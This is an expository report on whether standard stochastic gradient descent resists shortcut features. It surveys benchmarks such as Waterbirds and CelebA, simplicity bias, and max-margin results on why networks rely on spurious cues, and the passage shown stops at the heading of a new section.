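# Does standard stochastic gradient descent reliably resist shortcut features? How learning rate and other training settings change the answer

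## What does it mean to say that SGD favours or resists shortcuts?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual procedure for training neural networks. It adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, each computed from a small sample of the training examples, until the network's outputs fit the labels. Many different settings of the weights often fit the labels equally well, and SGD's tendency to reach one kind of solution rather than another is its inductive bias. This bias matters when the training data contain a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard definition of shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. Later authors also use the word for the cue that such a rule picks up, which is the more useful sense here.

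If most waterbirds in a set of photographs are over water and most landbirds are over land, a network could tell the two apart in nearly every photograph from either the bird or the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset with this pattern, called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto ocean, lake and forest scenes from another, so that 95% of the birds in the training data have the matching background. The training set has 4,795 images: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

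The bird is the core feature, the part of the input that determines the label in both training and test data. The background is the shortcut. The 4,555 images where background and label agree are the majority examples, and the other 240 are the minority examples. The minority share, written ρ, is 240/4,795, or about 0.05. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) call majority examples bias-aligned and minority examples bias-conflicting. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call the core feature the "stable" feature and use ρ for the majority share, so their ρ = 0.9 is a minority share of 0.1.

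A rule that uses only the background scores 95% on the training images but 0% on the minority ones, so average accuracy on similarly skewed test data is a poor guide. The usual replacement is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of label and shortcut. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the standard way got every training image right and reached 97.3% average test accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Other researchers report unbiased test accuracy, which is accuracy on test data where the shortcut carries no information about the label. Nam and colleagues arrange this by including equally many examples of every combination, so a shortcut-only rule scores 50% with two classes and 10% with ten. The two measures can differ a lot for the same network. In a two-class task, a network that gets every majority example and 60% of each minority group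 right has an unbiased accuracy of 80% and a worst-group accuracy of 60%.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) formally divide the input into a core part and a spurious part in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. Given the label, the core part has the same distribution in training and test data, while the distribution of the spurious part changes. They also assume, as most work on this question does, that the core feature predicts the training label perfectly and the shortcut only imperfectly. Puli and colleagues call such problems perception tasks. Once the bird is known, the background adds nothing about the label, so the best possible predictor on the training distribution ignores it. If a trained network uses the background anyway, the cause must be the finite sample, the architecture or the training procedure.

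### The update rule, and what "default" leaves open

At each step SGD draws b examples at random from the training set and changes the weights w as follows:

w ← w − η · (1/b) · Σ ∇ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; w))

The sum runs over the b examples drawn, where b is the batch size. Here f(x; w) is the network's output on input x, and the loss ℓ measures how badly that output misses the label y. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the weights in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. The learning rate η sets the size of the move. When the batch is the whole training set, nothing is random and the procedure is full-batch gradient descent. With smaller batches, each step follows a noisy estimate of the full gradient. A Waterbirds batch of 128 contains, on average, about six minority images, including between one and two waterbirds on land.

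Many papers compare their results with what SGD does "by default". Puli and colleagues give the most explicit definition. Their "default-ERM" is gradient-based optimisation of cross-entropy. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, means minimising the average loss on the training data, and cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. This definition fixes the loss and rules out any special correction for shortcuts, but it leaves open other choices that every experiment requires: the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, stopping rule, weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights) and initial weights.

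The settings that count as default training differ even within a single paper. Sagawa and colleagues trained their standard image models from pretrained weights, using SGD with momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to each step. They used a batch size of 128 and a weight decay of 0.0001. On Waterbirds they trained for 300 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.001, and on their face dataset for 50 passes at 0.0001. These were the highest learning rates at which training was stable. For their standard language model they used a different optimiser, AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight separately, with a batch size of 32, a learning rate that started at 0.00002 and decayed, and no weight decay. In the supplement to their paper, Barsbey and colleagues question whether "default" SGD has any single behaviour that a method can rely on.

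### A model with four points

Photographs are too complicated for proofs. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reduced the situation to two numbers per example. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input is

x = (y, Bz)

where z equals y with probability 1−ρ and −y with probability ρ. The first coordinate is the core feature and simply is the label. The second is a copy of the label, scaled by B and sometimes wrong. All the data therefore sit on four points, (±1, ±B), which match the four groups of birds. With ρ = 0.05 and equally common classes, each majority point holds 47.5% of the data and each minority point 2.5%.

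When B is above 1, the shortcut is larger in scale than the core feature, so a given weight on it changes the output more and also receives larger gradients. Puli and colleagues set B to 10 in their experiment and appended 298 coordinates of random noise, which give a classifier another way to fit the minority examples. They chose the scaling to mirror earlier evidence that networks typically learn shortcuts first. The model can therefore show what happens when a shortcut is easier to learn, but it cannot explain why a background should be easier to learn than a bird, because it assumes that difference from the start.

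A linear classifier on these data has a weight u on the core coordinate and a weight v on the shortcut, and its output is uy + vBz. Multiplying the output by the label gives the margin, which says how far an example lies on the correct side of the decision boundary and is negative when the classifier gets the example wrong. Since y times z is +1 for majority examples and −1 for minority ones, the margins are:

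- u + Bv for every majority example
- u − Bv for every minority example

Suppose v is zero or positive. If v is zero, the classifier ignores the shortcut and all the margins are equal. If v is above zero but Bv is below u, the classifier makes no mistakes but still uses the shortcut, so the minority examples sit closer to the boundary than the majority ones. If Bv exceeds u, it gets every minority example wrong. "Relies on the shortcut" therefore has a mild reading (v is above zero) and a severe one (Bv exceeds u). Puli and colleagues prove the severe one for the noisy version of the model, under conditions on B, the number of coordinates and the size of the minority. The Waterbirds network with 60.0% worst-group accuracy looks closer to the mild one, because it still classifies more than half of its worst group correctly.

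### Four claims that are easy to run together

Statements about what SGD does with shortcuts usually amount to one of the following.

- SGD learns the shortcut first. In the four-point model, Bv grows faster than u early in training. Nam and colleagues reported this order for shortcuts that are easier to learn than the core feature, *Complexity Matters* (2024) adds that easier shortcuts delay the core feature more, and LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved the order for a two-layer network whose label depends on two input bits jointly and whose shortcut is a single bit.
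- The finished model's predictions lean on the shortcut. Here Bv is still large relative to u when training stops, and Puli and colleagues, who hold this of default-ERM, trace it to a preference for large margins.
- The network represents the core feature internally, whatever its predictions follow. In the toy model u is well above zero even if Bv outweighs it; Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, hold that this is often the case in real networks.
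- SGD itself pushes the finished model towards the core feature. This is a comparison: SGD ends with a smaller ratio of Bv to u than some other procedure would reach on the same loss, and Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, hold it for SGD as against full-batch gradient descent.

None of these contradicts any other, but they are only loosely related. If B is 10, u is 1 and v is 0.2, the majority margin is 3 and the minority margin is −1. The classifier then fails on every minority example, yet its weight on the core feature is good enough that it would make no mistakes if someone set v to zero. The order in which features are learned also doesn't determine which one dominates at the end of training. For example, u may be only 0.1 when Bv is 0.5 and still overtake it later.

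The claim about SGD's own push needs the most care, because it sounds like a claim that the finished model is safe. Suppose full-batch gradient descent ends with Bv at twice u, and SGD ends with it at one and a half times u. SGD has pushed towards the core feature, but both classifiers still get every minority example wrong. Standard SGD reliably resists shortcuts only if the push exists, is large enough to change predictions, and is stable.

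In this report, a claim about SGD is "stable" if it stays true when the learning rate, batch size, optimiser, weight decay, training length, network or dataset changes within the range that people ordinarily use. This is unrelated to the "stable feature" of Puli and colleagues, and to "stable optimisation", which only means that the loss does not diverge. A result can be sound without being stable in this sense. For example, the 60.0% on Waterbirds is a clear measurement at one learning rate and one batch size, but by itself it is no evidence about a learning rate ten times larger.

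The best-known methods that build on SGD's default behaviour do not assume that it resists shortcuts. *Learning from Failure* and *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) use one network's errors to find minority examples for training another, which assumes that the first network learns the shortcut before the core feature. A strong push towards the core feature would not help these methods, because it would remove the errors they use. Kirichenko and colleagues' Deep Feature Reweighting, a form of last-layer retraining, keeps a trained network's features and refits only its final linear layer on data with balanced groups, so the network must already contain the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar single out *Just Train Twice* and Deep Feature Reweighting as resting on assumptions about learned features that still lack a theoretical justification.

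### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from a small number of datasets.

- Waterbirds has the bird type as its label and the background as its shortcut, with a minority share of 0.05. The test images put each class on land and on water equally often, and authors usually report worst-group accuracy.
- CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The label is whether the hair is blond, and the shortcut is gender. Of 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men, the smallest group.
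- Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits from ten classes, most of them in the colour that goes with their class. The digit is the label and the colour is the shortcut. Nam and colleagues used minority shares from 0.005 to 0.05.
- Dominoes images stack two pictures. In the version of Kirichenko and colleagues the top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1 and is the shortcut, while the bottom half is the core feature and shows a harder pair of classes, such as cars and trucks from the CIFAR-10 photo collection. That pairing goes by the name MNIST-CIFAR, and Barsbey and colleagues extend it to ten classes.
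- MultiNLI asks whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence, which often accompanies contradiction.
- CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic. The shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity, and Liu and colleagues take the worst accuracy over 16 overlapping groups, one toxic and one non-toxic for each of eight identities.

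Networks for Waterbirds and CelebA usually start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and networks for the two text datasets usually start from a pretrained language model. Some of what looks like a tendency of SGD on these four datasets may therefore come from the pretraining. The Dominoes networks of Kirichenko and colleagues were not pretrained, so they are a cleaner test of SGD itself, though on much more artificial images.

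## Which feature does SGD learn first?

SGD learns the easier feature first in nearly every setting researchers have studied. Simplicity bias is the general tendency of networks to learn simple functions of the input before complex ones, or instead of them. The evidence that networks learn simple functions first is much stronger than the evidence that they learn them instead of complex ones.

*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) compared networks during training with linear classifiers. In the first passes through the data, a linear classifier explained almost all of the network's improvement. The network kept this linear part even when training continued until there were no errors left. *Position* (2026), an argument for studying how networks change during training, collects similar later findings that networks learn differences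 between the class averages first, then covariances, and only later higher-order statistics.

The same paper cautions that the real bias may be towards patterns that occur often, which merely happen to be simple. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) gives some support to a role for frequency. It finds that in linear networks, shortcuts arising from unequal group sizes correspond to the directions with the largest eigenvalues, which gradient descent fits fastest. But frequency can't fully explain the bias on a dataset like Waterbirds, where the bird agrees with the label more often than the background does.

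### Simple features that displace better ones

The best-known evidence that SGD learns simple features instead of complex ones comes from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). Earlier authors had left "simple" vague, so Shah and colleagues built data in which it has an exact meaning. Each input coordinate is a separate feature, and its complexity is the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible from that coordinate alone. In a linear coordinate, positive examples lie on one side of zero and negative examples on the other, so one piece is enough. In a "5-slab" coordinate, the two classes alternate over five intervals, which takes four pieces, and a 7-slab coordinate takes six.

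One way to find out which features a trained network uses is to replace one feature's values with values drawn at random from other examples, so that the feature no longer carries information about the label. On data with one linear coordinate and 49 5-slab coordinates, all perfectly predictive, randomising the linear coordinate reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while randomising all the slabs at once did not change it. The same networks could learn the slabs, and reached 100% accuracy on them once the linear coordinate was removed. The result was the same on MNIST-CIFAR images. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the handwritten digit and ignored the car or truck, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only those pictures.

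In these experiments the simple feature is never wrong, so the minority share is zero and a network can fit the training data using that feature alone. Shah and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the usual shortcut problem. They added noise to the linear coordinate so that it indicated the wrong label in 5% of examples, and kept 49 perfectly predictive 7-slab coordinates. The networks still used only the linear coordinate. They reached 98% to 99.9% accuracy on the training data but only about 95% on test data, so they had memorised most of the exceptions without learning the slab coordinates that predict them correctly.

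This result held over a wide range of settings. For each of six small networks, Shah and colleagues searched 180 combinations of learning rate (0.001 to 0.3), batch size (4 to 256), momentum and weight decay, and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. A network that had learned the slabs would have scored close to 100% and been selected, so evidently none of the combinations produced one. They note that this doesn't show that SGD can't learn the slabs. The starting weights did make a difference. When training began from a network that already relied on the slabs, the finished network still relied on them to some extent, but it also used the linear coordinate.

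### How much easier must the shortcut be?

The four-point model gives a rough answer. With cross-entropy loss and two classes, an example with margin m pulls on the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is the probability that the classifier still gives to the wrong label. At the start both weights are zero, so this factor is 1/2 for every example. All examples push the core weight u upwards, while majority examples push the shortcut weight v up and minority examples push it down. The initial rates of growth are therefore:

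- 1/2 for the core feature's contribution, u
- B²(1 − 2ρ)/2 for the shortcut's contribution, Bv

SGD initially learns the shortcut faster than the core feature if B²(1 − 2ρ) is above 1. One factor of B comes from the larger gradient and the other from the larger input. With B = 10 and ρ = 0.05, SGD initially learns the shortcut 90 times as fast as the core feature.

Conditions of this form appear in several other models. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) studies a two-layer network whose inputs are the sum of a core vector, a shortcut vector and noise. Its formulas for early training give exactly the condition above if B is the ratio of the two vectors' lengths and the classes are equally common. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues,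 2023) analyses a small convolutional network with a cubic activation function and gets B³(1 − 2ρ) > 1. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives B(1 − 2ρ) > 1, and in its experiments a linear model's behaviour changed at about that boundary.

With a minority share of 0.05, all three conditions hold once the shortcut is between 4% and 11% stronger than the core feature. The imbalance Waterbirds is known for makes it possible for the network to learn the shortcut first, but the order depends mainly on which feature is stronger. Deng and colleagues show that the network learns the core feature rapidly when it is the stronger one, even with unequal groups. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports a similar reversal in handwritten digits with a misleading pixel. SGD's simplicity bias helped when the pixel was faint and hurt when it was bright.

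### When the core feature stays unlearned

Yang and colleagues also followed their network to the end of its early, nearly linear phase. By then, the features' contributions to the output depend on their noise-to-signal ratios. A feature's ratio, R, is how much it varies from example to example relative to its size. For majority examples, the core feature's contribution is at most about √2 · R(shortcut)/R(core), plus terms that vanish as the dataset and the input dimension grow. If the background looks much the same in every picture and the birds vary a lot, this bound is close to zero.

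This happens because both features indicate the label among majority examples, like two measurements of the same quantity, and a least-squares fit puts most of its weight on the less noisy one. The core feature is right more often, but this makes no difference because the theorem assumes that minority examples become a vanishing fraction of the data.

Yang and colleagues checked the pattern on real networks. In a small convolutional network trained on Colored MNIST, the output on majority images depended almost entirely on colour up to the second pass through the data. Early in training on Waterbirds, the output barely changed when the input was reduced to only the background, but changed a lot when it was reduced to only the bird.

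They go on to say that the network stays mostly invariant to the core feature throughout training. This part is an argument and not a theorem: once the shortcut has brought the loss on majority examples close to zero, little is left to change the network's treatment of them. The proof itself stops when the nearly linear phase ends. It also uses squared loss instead of cross-entropy, a learning rate far below the input dimension, and an extra assumption that the linear approximation still holds when the network sees one feature in isolation. They tested that assumption on Colored MNIST but did not prove it. (Their correction method, SPARE, needs only the early separation between majority and minority examples.)

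### An XOR label with a one-bit shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar removed several of these restrictions in June 2026. They followed a nonlinear network, trained with cross-entropy loss, through a whole training run without using a linear approximation. Each input has d bits, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two bits, so it is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. The third bit is the shortcut and agrees with the label except in a fraction ρ of examples. The remaining bits are random.

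The shortcut's advantage is that it predicts the label on its own, whereas each of the first two bits is uninformative without the other, and no linear classifier can compute their XOR. Unlike in the four-point model, the shortcut has no advantage in size, because all the bits have the same scale.

The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the bits, replaces the sum with zero if it is negative (the ReLU function), and multiplies the result by an output weight a. All weights start small, at scale θ, and SGD trains both layers together. Training is "online", which means that every step uses a batch of new examples.

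The first phase, Ia, is very short, lasting about √(log d / d)/η steps. A unit with a positive output weight helps on majority examples only if its weight on the shortcut bit is also positive. With random starting weights, the two signs differ in about half the units. The gradient pushes the shortcut weights of these units through zero until the signs agree.

In phase Ib, which takes about log log d/η steps, the shortcut grows exponentially. The gradient on a unit's shortcut weight is roughly a(½ − ρ), so it is proportional to the output weight, and the output weight grows along with the unit's other weights. The two layers therefore reinforce each other, and each step adds an amount proportional to what is already there:

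change in shortcut weight per step ≈ η · (current shortcut weight + θ), up to constant factors

The weights on the XOR feature can compound in the same way, but the fixed term that starts this growth is smaller by a factor of about √d. The two XOR bits produce a useful gradient only on examples where they decide whether the unit switches on, and such examples are rare while the bits' weights are small. The shortcut therefore gets a large head start, even though nothing suppresses the XOR feature yet. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions follow the third bit on almost every input.

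Phase II takes up most of the run, and the shortcut starts to suppress the core feature during it. The margins are now nearly equal and opposite, at about +γ for majority examples and −γ for minority ones, and γ grows with the square of the shortcut weights. For majority examples, the factor 1/(1 + eᵐ) falls from 0.5 at the start to below 0.05 at a margin of 3, and it keeps falling exponentially as γ rises. These examples could teach the network XOR as well as any others, but it already classifies them correctly, so they barely change its weights. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) had described this mechanism in a simpler setting, where a small shift of the training points in a two-dimensional dataset let a network separate the classes along one axis. The network then ignored the other axis.

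Minority examples still produce large gradients because the network gets them badly wrong. The theorem therefore requires them to be scarce, with ρ shrinking faster than 1/log d as d grows. During phase II, γ reaches about log log d, and the majority's gradient falls to about 1/log d of its original size. If ρ is smaller than 1/log d, the minority's combined gradient never becomes strong enough to stop the shortcut from growing.

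Under these conditions, with probability approaching 1, accuracy tends to 1 on majority examples and to 0 on minority examples as d grows (Theorem 3.2). The network therefore does much worse than guessing on minority examples. This happens with about as much data as would be enough to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

### How far the theorem reaches

The result covers SGD only when the learning rate η is far below 1/(log d)³, where SGD behaves almost like full-batch gradient descent. The length of every phase is proportional to 1/η, so halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps and changes nothing else that the theorem describes. This analysis therefore could not reveal any effect the learning rate might have on which feature SGD learns first.

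The proof requires batches much larger than d(log d)⁶/θ² to keep each step close to the step that infinite data would give. This removes most of the noise characteristic of SGD. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528, so even a batch of d examples would be more than 30 times the size of the whole Waterbirds training set.

The phases seem to occur even when these conditions are not strictly met. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations show them with d = 100, a learning rate of 0.05 and a batch size of 5,000, which is well outside the formal limits. But 5,000 fresh examples of 100 bits each give a very accurate gradient, so the simulations are little guide to small batches. LaBonte and Muthukumar say that batches of one example, or repeated passes over the same data, would require different techniques. The theorem therefore leaves open whether large steps and small batches change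 the outcome. Shah and colleagues' search included batches of 4 and learning rates up to 0.3, and they found no setting where the model stopped relying on the simple feature, but they ran it on only one synthetic dataset.

The condition on ρ matters at least as much, because real datasets have a fixed minority share. The analysis of phases Ia and Ib holds for a constant ρ, so the claim that SGD learns the shortcut first does not require the extreme correlation, which is needed only for the suppression of the core feature.

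### What happens when the minority share stays fixed

LaBonte and Muthukumar study this case with simulations and a simplified calculation, and call the evidence preliminary. The shortcut weights first grow exponentially, as before, but then overshoot the level at which the minority's downward pull balances the majority's upward pull. They start to shrink, so they suppress the core feature less. For large enough ρ, several hidden units learn XOR at around step 500, and the network eventually classifies both groups perfectly.

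The two groups' gradients on the shortcut cancel when the margin γ equals log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is about 2.9 for a minority share ρ of 0.05. At that point both groups still push the core feature upwards, but their combined gradient is only 2ρ(1 − ρ), or 0.095, compared with 0.5 at the start of training.

In the simplified model, which has a single hidden unit and a vanishingly small learning rate, the XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate

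2ρ(1 − ρ) · log((1 − ρ)/ρ)

and overtakes the shortcut for any fixed ρ between 0 and ½. The minority share only determines how long this takes. The rate is about 0.28 for ρ = 0.05 and about 0.053 for ρ = 0.005, so with the rarer minority the core feature needs more than five times as long to catch up. This puts Theorem 3.2 in a different light. It shows that the core feature loses within a certain training budget when minority examples are extremely rare, which is weaker than saying that SGD never learns it.

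The network retains the shortcut when it learns XOR. In the simulations, the hidden units split into two sets, one for each feature, and the XOR set is larger when ρ is larger. *Complexity Matters* had already reported such a split from experiments. A network like this classifies both groups of examples correctly, but the shortcut still affects its outputs, which is the mild form of reliance in the four-point model.

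In these simulations, training longer also means training on more data, because every batch is new. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict a similar transition from the amount of data alone. They treat learning as compression, where a more complex rule takes longer to describe but leaves fewer exceptions to list. Using a complex core feature shortens the total description only once the dataset contains enough exceptions to the shortcut. The networks in their partly synthetic benchmark switched features in the predicted order.

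Ordinary training goes over a fixed dataset many times, which may prevent the late recovery. In the online model, minority examples keep producing large gradients until the network learns XOR, because it can't classify new ones correctly any other way. A large network trained on Waterbirds can instead memorise the few waterbirds on land. Their gradients then fade too, and the network gets little further signal for telling the birds apart. This seems to have happened to Shah and colleagues' networks, which reached near-perfect accuracy on training data and 95% on test data.

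## Why use the shortcut when the core feature alone would fit the data?

A network can fit its minority examples without memorising them. In the four-point model, a classifier with weight only on the core coordinate gets every training example right, and increasing that weight brings its cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero. So the fact that SGD learns the shortcut first doesn't explain why the finished model still uses it. The usual theoretical explanation is that, of all the classifiers that fit the training data, gradient descent drifts towards the one with the largest margins relative to the size of its weights. A shortcut can make large margins possible with smaller weights.

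### Where gradient descent is heading

With two classes, the cross-entropy of an example with margin m is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which falls as m grows but never reaches zero. Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly. In a linear classifier, doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss. No weights therefore minimize the loss, and they keep growing as long as training continues, although the predicted class depends only on their direction.

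Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that for linear classifiers this direction converges to that of the max-margin solution. This solution is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The loss has no penalty on length, so the preference for a short vector is implicit regularisation, meaning that it comes from the update rule itself.

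This preference exists because an example's effect on the weights shrinks exponentially as its margin grows. The effect is about 150 times as strong at a margin of 5 as at a margin of 10. Almost all further change in the weights therefore comes from the few examples with the smallest margins, which determine the direction of the weights in the long run. The result holds from any starting weights if the learning rate is below a limit that depends on the data.

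*Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (2020) lists similar results for SGD and for several simple kinds of network. *Position* cites an extension to a broad class of deep networks, along with experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR photographs in which margins kept growing during training. (Adam, a popular alternative to SGD, maximises a different margin, which a later section takes up.)

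### The four-point model: a shortcut that fades very slowly

In the four-point model, the max-margin solution ignores the shortcut. It has to satisfy u + Bv ≥ 1 for majority examples and u − Bv ≥ 1 for minority ones, and the shortest solution is u = 1 and v = 0, whatever B and ρ are. Real classifiers trained on what looks like the same problem do rely on the shortcut, and Nagarajan and colleagues set out to explain why. They found two ways this can happen, which they named statistical skew and geometric skew.

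Statistical skew comes from the unequal number of examples in the two groups, and it matters because training stops after a finite time. The calculation is simplest with exponential loss, e⁻ᵐ, which behaves like cross-entropy at large margins. The average loss is

(1 − ρ)·e^−(u + Bv) + ρ·e^−(u − Bv)

For any fixed core weight u, this is lowest when the two groups pull equally hard on the shortcut weight, which happens at

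v = (1/2B) · ln((1 − ρ)/ρ)

With B = 2 and ρ = 0.05, the best shortcut weight is v = 0.74, so the shortcut contributes Bv = 1.47 to the output. At that weight, the model misclassifies minority examples until u exceeds 1.47. (With cross-entropy, the threshold is about 1.8.) Nagarajan and colleagues show that v, starting from zero, can approach the best weight but never exceed it.

The core weight u has no such ceiling. Once v has settled, the loss is 0.44·e⁻ᵘ, so u grows roughly like ln(0.44t), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. It passes 1.47 by t = 8, and from then on the classifier makes no mistakes. But the shortcut's contribution doesn't fall to a tenth of the core feature's until u reaches 14.7, when t is about 5.7 million. At a learning rate of 0.001, that is 5.7 billion steps.

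A rarer minority makes the problem worse. With ρ = 0.005, the threshold for u rises from 1.47 to 2.65, and reaching it can take about 12 times as long. Nagarajan and colleagues prove more generally that, in datasets where the max-margin solution ignores the shortcut, the shortcut's contribution relative to the core feature's falls only as 1/ln t, multiplied by a factor that grows as the minority gets rarer.

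They also isolated the effect in neural networks. They built a balanced dataset in which every image appears twice, once with a shortcut that agrees with its label and once with a shortcut that disagrees. They made a second dataset by duplicating the images whose shortcut agrees until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. Duplicates add no new constraints, so the max-margin solution is the same for both datasets. Even so, networks trained on the second dataset were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut at test time, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR photographs.

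### Memorising the exceptions makes the shortcut cheap

Unlike the points in the four-point model, each real image has details of its own, which a large network can use to memorise it. A second example adds such details by giving each of 100 training points a private coordinate, which equals 10 times the label for that point and zero for every other point. A weight of 0.1 on a private coordinate raises that point's margin by 1, leaves all other margins unchanged and adds only 0.01 to the squared length of the weight vector.

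The core feature still predicts the label perfectly, and the classifier could use it alone with a weight vector of squared length 1. With B = 2, the max-margin solutions for 5 and 20 minority points are as follows.

| | 5 minority points | 20 minority points |
|---|---|---|
| Core weight u | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Shortcut weight v | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Margin from memorising, each majority point | 0.21 | 0.30 |
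| Margin from memorising, each minority point | 1.27 | 0.86 |
| Output margin on a new majority point | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Output margin on a new minority point | −0.27 | 0.14 |

With 5 minority points, the classifier uses the shortcut to gain margin on the 95 majority points and memorises the 5 exceptions. Its squared length is 0.26, compared with 0.50 for the best solution that ignores the shortcut but may still memorise. All 100 training margins are exactly 1, so the training results show no problem, but the classifier gets every new minority point wrong because it hasn't memorised those points. With 20 minority points, there are too many exceptions for this approach to give the shortest solution, and the classifier gets new minority points right. The change happens between 13 and 14 minority points.

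Whether the shortcut is worth using depends as much on how large the weights must be to memorise the exceptions as on how many exceptions there are. If the private coordinates have size 1 instead of 10, memorising adds 100 times as much to the squared length of the weights. With 5 minority points, the core weight is then 0.95, the shortcut weight is 0.02, and a new minority point has a margin of 0.91. The shortcut is no longer worth using, although its strength and its correlation with the label have not changed.

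One reason is geometric skew. In the example with 5 minority points, a classifier that ignores the shortcut needs a weight vector of length 0.71 to fit all the data, but only 0.22 to fit the minority. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution relies on the shortcut when this gap is large, and that its reliance is limited when the gap is small. Their argument assumes that fitting more data takes a longer weight vector, and they confirmed this on handwritten digits. They do not explain the growth, but suspect that larger datasets contain more of the rare, difficult images.

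Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, describe the same trade-off as a bias towards memorising as few examples as possible. In their model the core feature is noisy, so a classifier that relies on it has to memorise a fixed fraction of all examples. A classifier that relies on a cleaner shortcut has to memorise only the minority examples. They prove that, with enough noise coordinates and a minority share of at most 1/2001, the max-margin solution misclassifies at least two thirds of some group. The example above shows that the argument doesn't require a noisy core feature.

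Their experiments varied model size. On CelebA, worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to over 60% for networks large enough to fit every training image. But these networks were trained with extra weight on the smaller groups. With ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every size, so these results don't show that default training fails because networks are too large.

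The same reasoning explains why giving minority examples more weight often fails in large models. Weighting changes how much each example contributes to the loss but leaves the margin constraints unchanged, so the max-margin solution stays the same. Discarding majority examples removes some of those constraints. In the example above, dropping 90 of the 95 majority points makes the shortcut weight exactly zero. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues reduced worst-group error to 15.1% by training a large network on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data.

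### The linear perception task

Puli and colleagues asked whether a model could still favour the shortcut when the core feature predicts every label perfectly and the model has fewer weights than training examples. In their version of the four-point model, the noise coordinates take random values in every example, unlike the private coordinates above, so memorising one example slightly changes the model's outputs on the others.

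Let n be the number of training examples, k the number of minority examples and d the number of coordinates. Their Theorem 1 states that there are constants C₁ and C₂ such that, for large enough n, the max-margin solution has Bv > u with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) if

- k < n/10
- d ≥ C₁ · k · log(3n)
- B > C₂ · √(d/k)

This is the severe form of reliance. On new minority examples, the noise adds nothing to the margin on average. The margin therefore centres on u − Bv, which is negative, so accuracy is at most 50%.

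The proof compares the lengths of classifiers' weight vectors. One classifier gives the core feature no weight, uses the shortcut for the majority, and memorises the minority by adding up their noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. This raises the minority margins in proportion to d but disturbs the majority margins only in proportion to √d. Its squared length is about 4k/d + 1/B². Any classifier with u ≥ Bv has a squared length of at least about 10k/d when d/k is large. If the shortcut is strong enough, 1/B² is negligible and the first classifier is shorter.

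The theorem's large constants limit how well it applies to ordinary datasets. C₁ in the proof is more than 5 million, so the theorem requires millions of coordinates for every minority example. The experiment had about three, so the evidence for the effect at an ordinary scale comes from the experiment. After 50,000 passes through 1,000 training examples with a minority share of 0.1, the linear classifier had a training loss of about 10⁻⁹ and no training errors. It classified about 90% of new majority examples correctly, but only about 30% of new minority ones. A two-layer network trained on similar data also did worse than chance on test data with a minority share of 0.9.

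The outcome depends on how much noise is available for memorising. In another run with 1,000 examples but 200 coordinates instead of 300, a linear classifier still gave the shortcut some weight but reached 100% test accuracy.

Puli and colleagues present the max-margin account as an alternative to simplicity bias. Simplicity bias may explain why a network learns a linear feature before a nonlinear one, but here both features are linear. The four-point calculation suggests that the two accounts are more compatible than this contrast implies, since the shortcut's early lead and the slow approach to the max-margin solution can each cause errors on minority examples.

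### Losses that keep the margins equal

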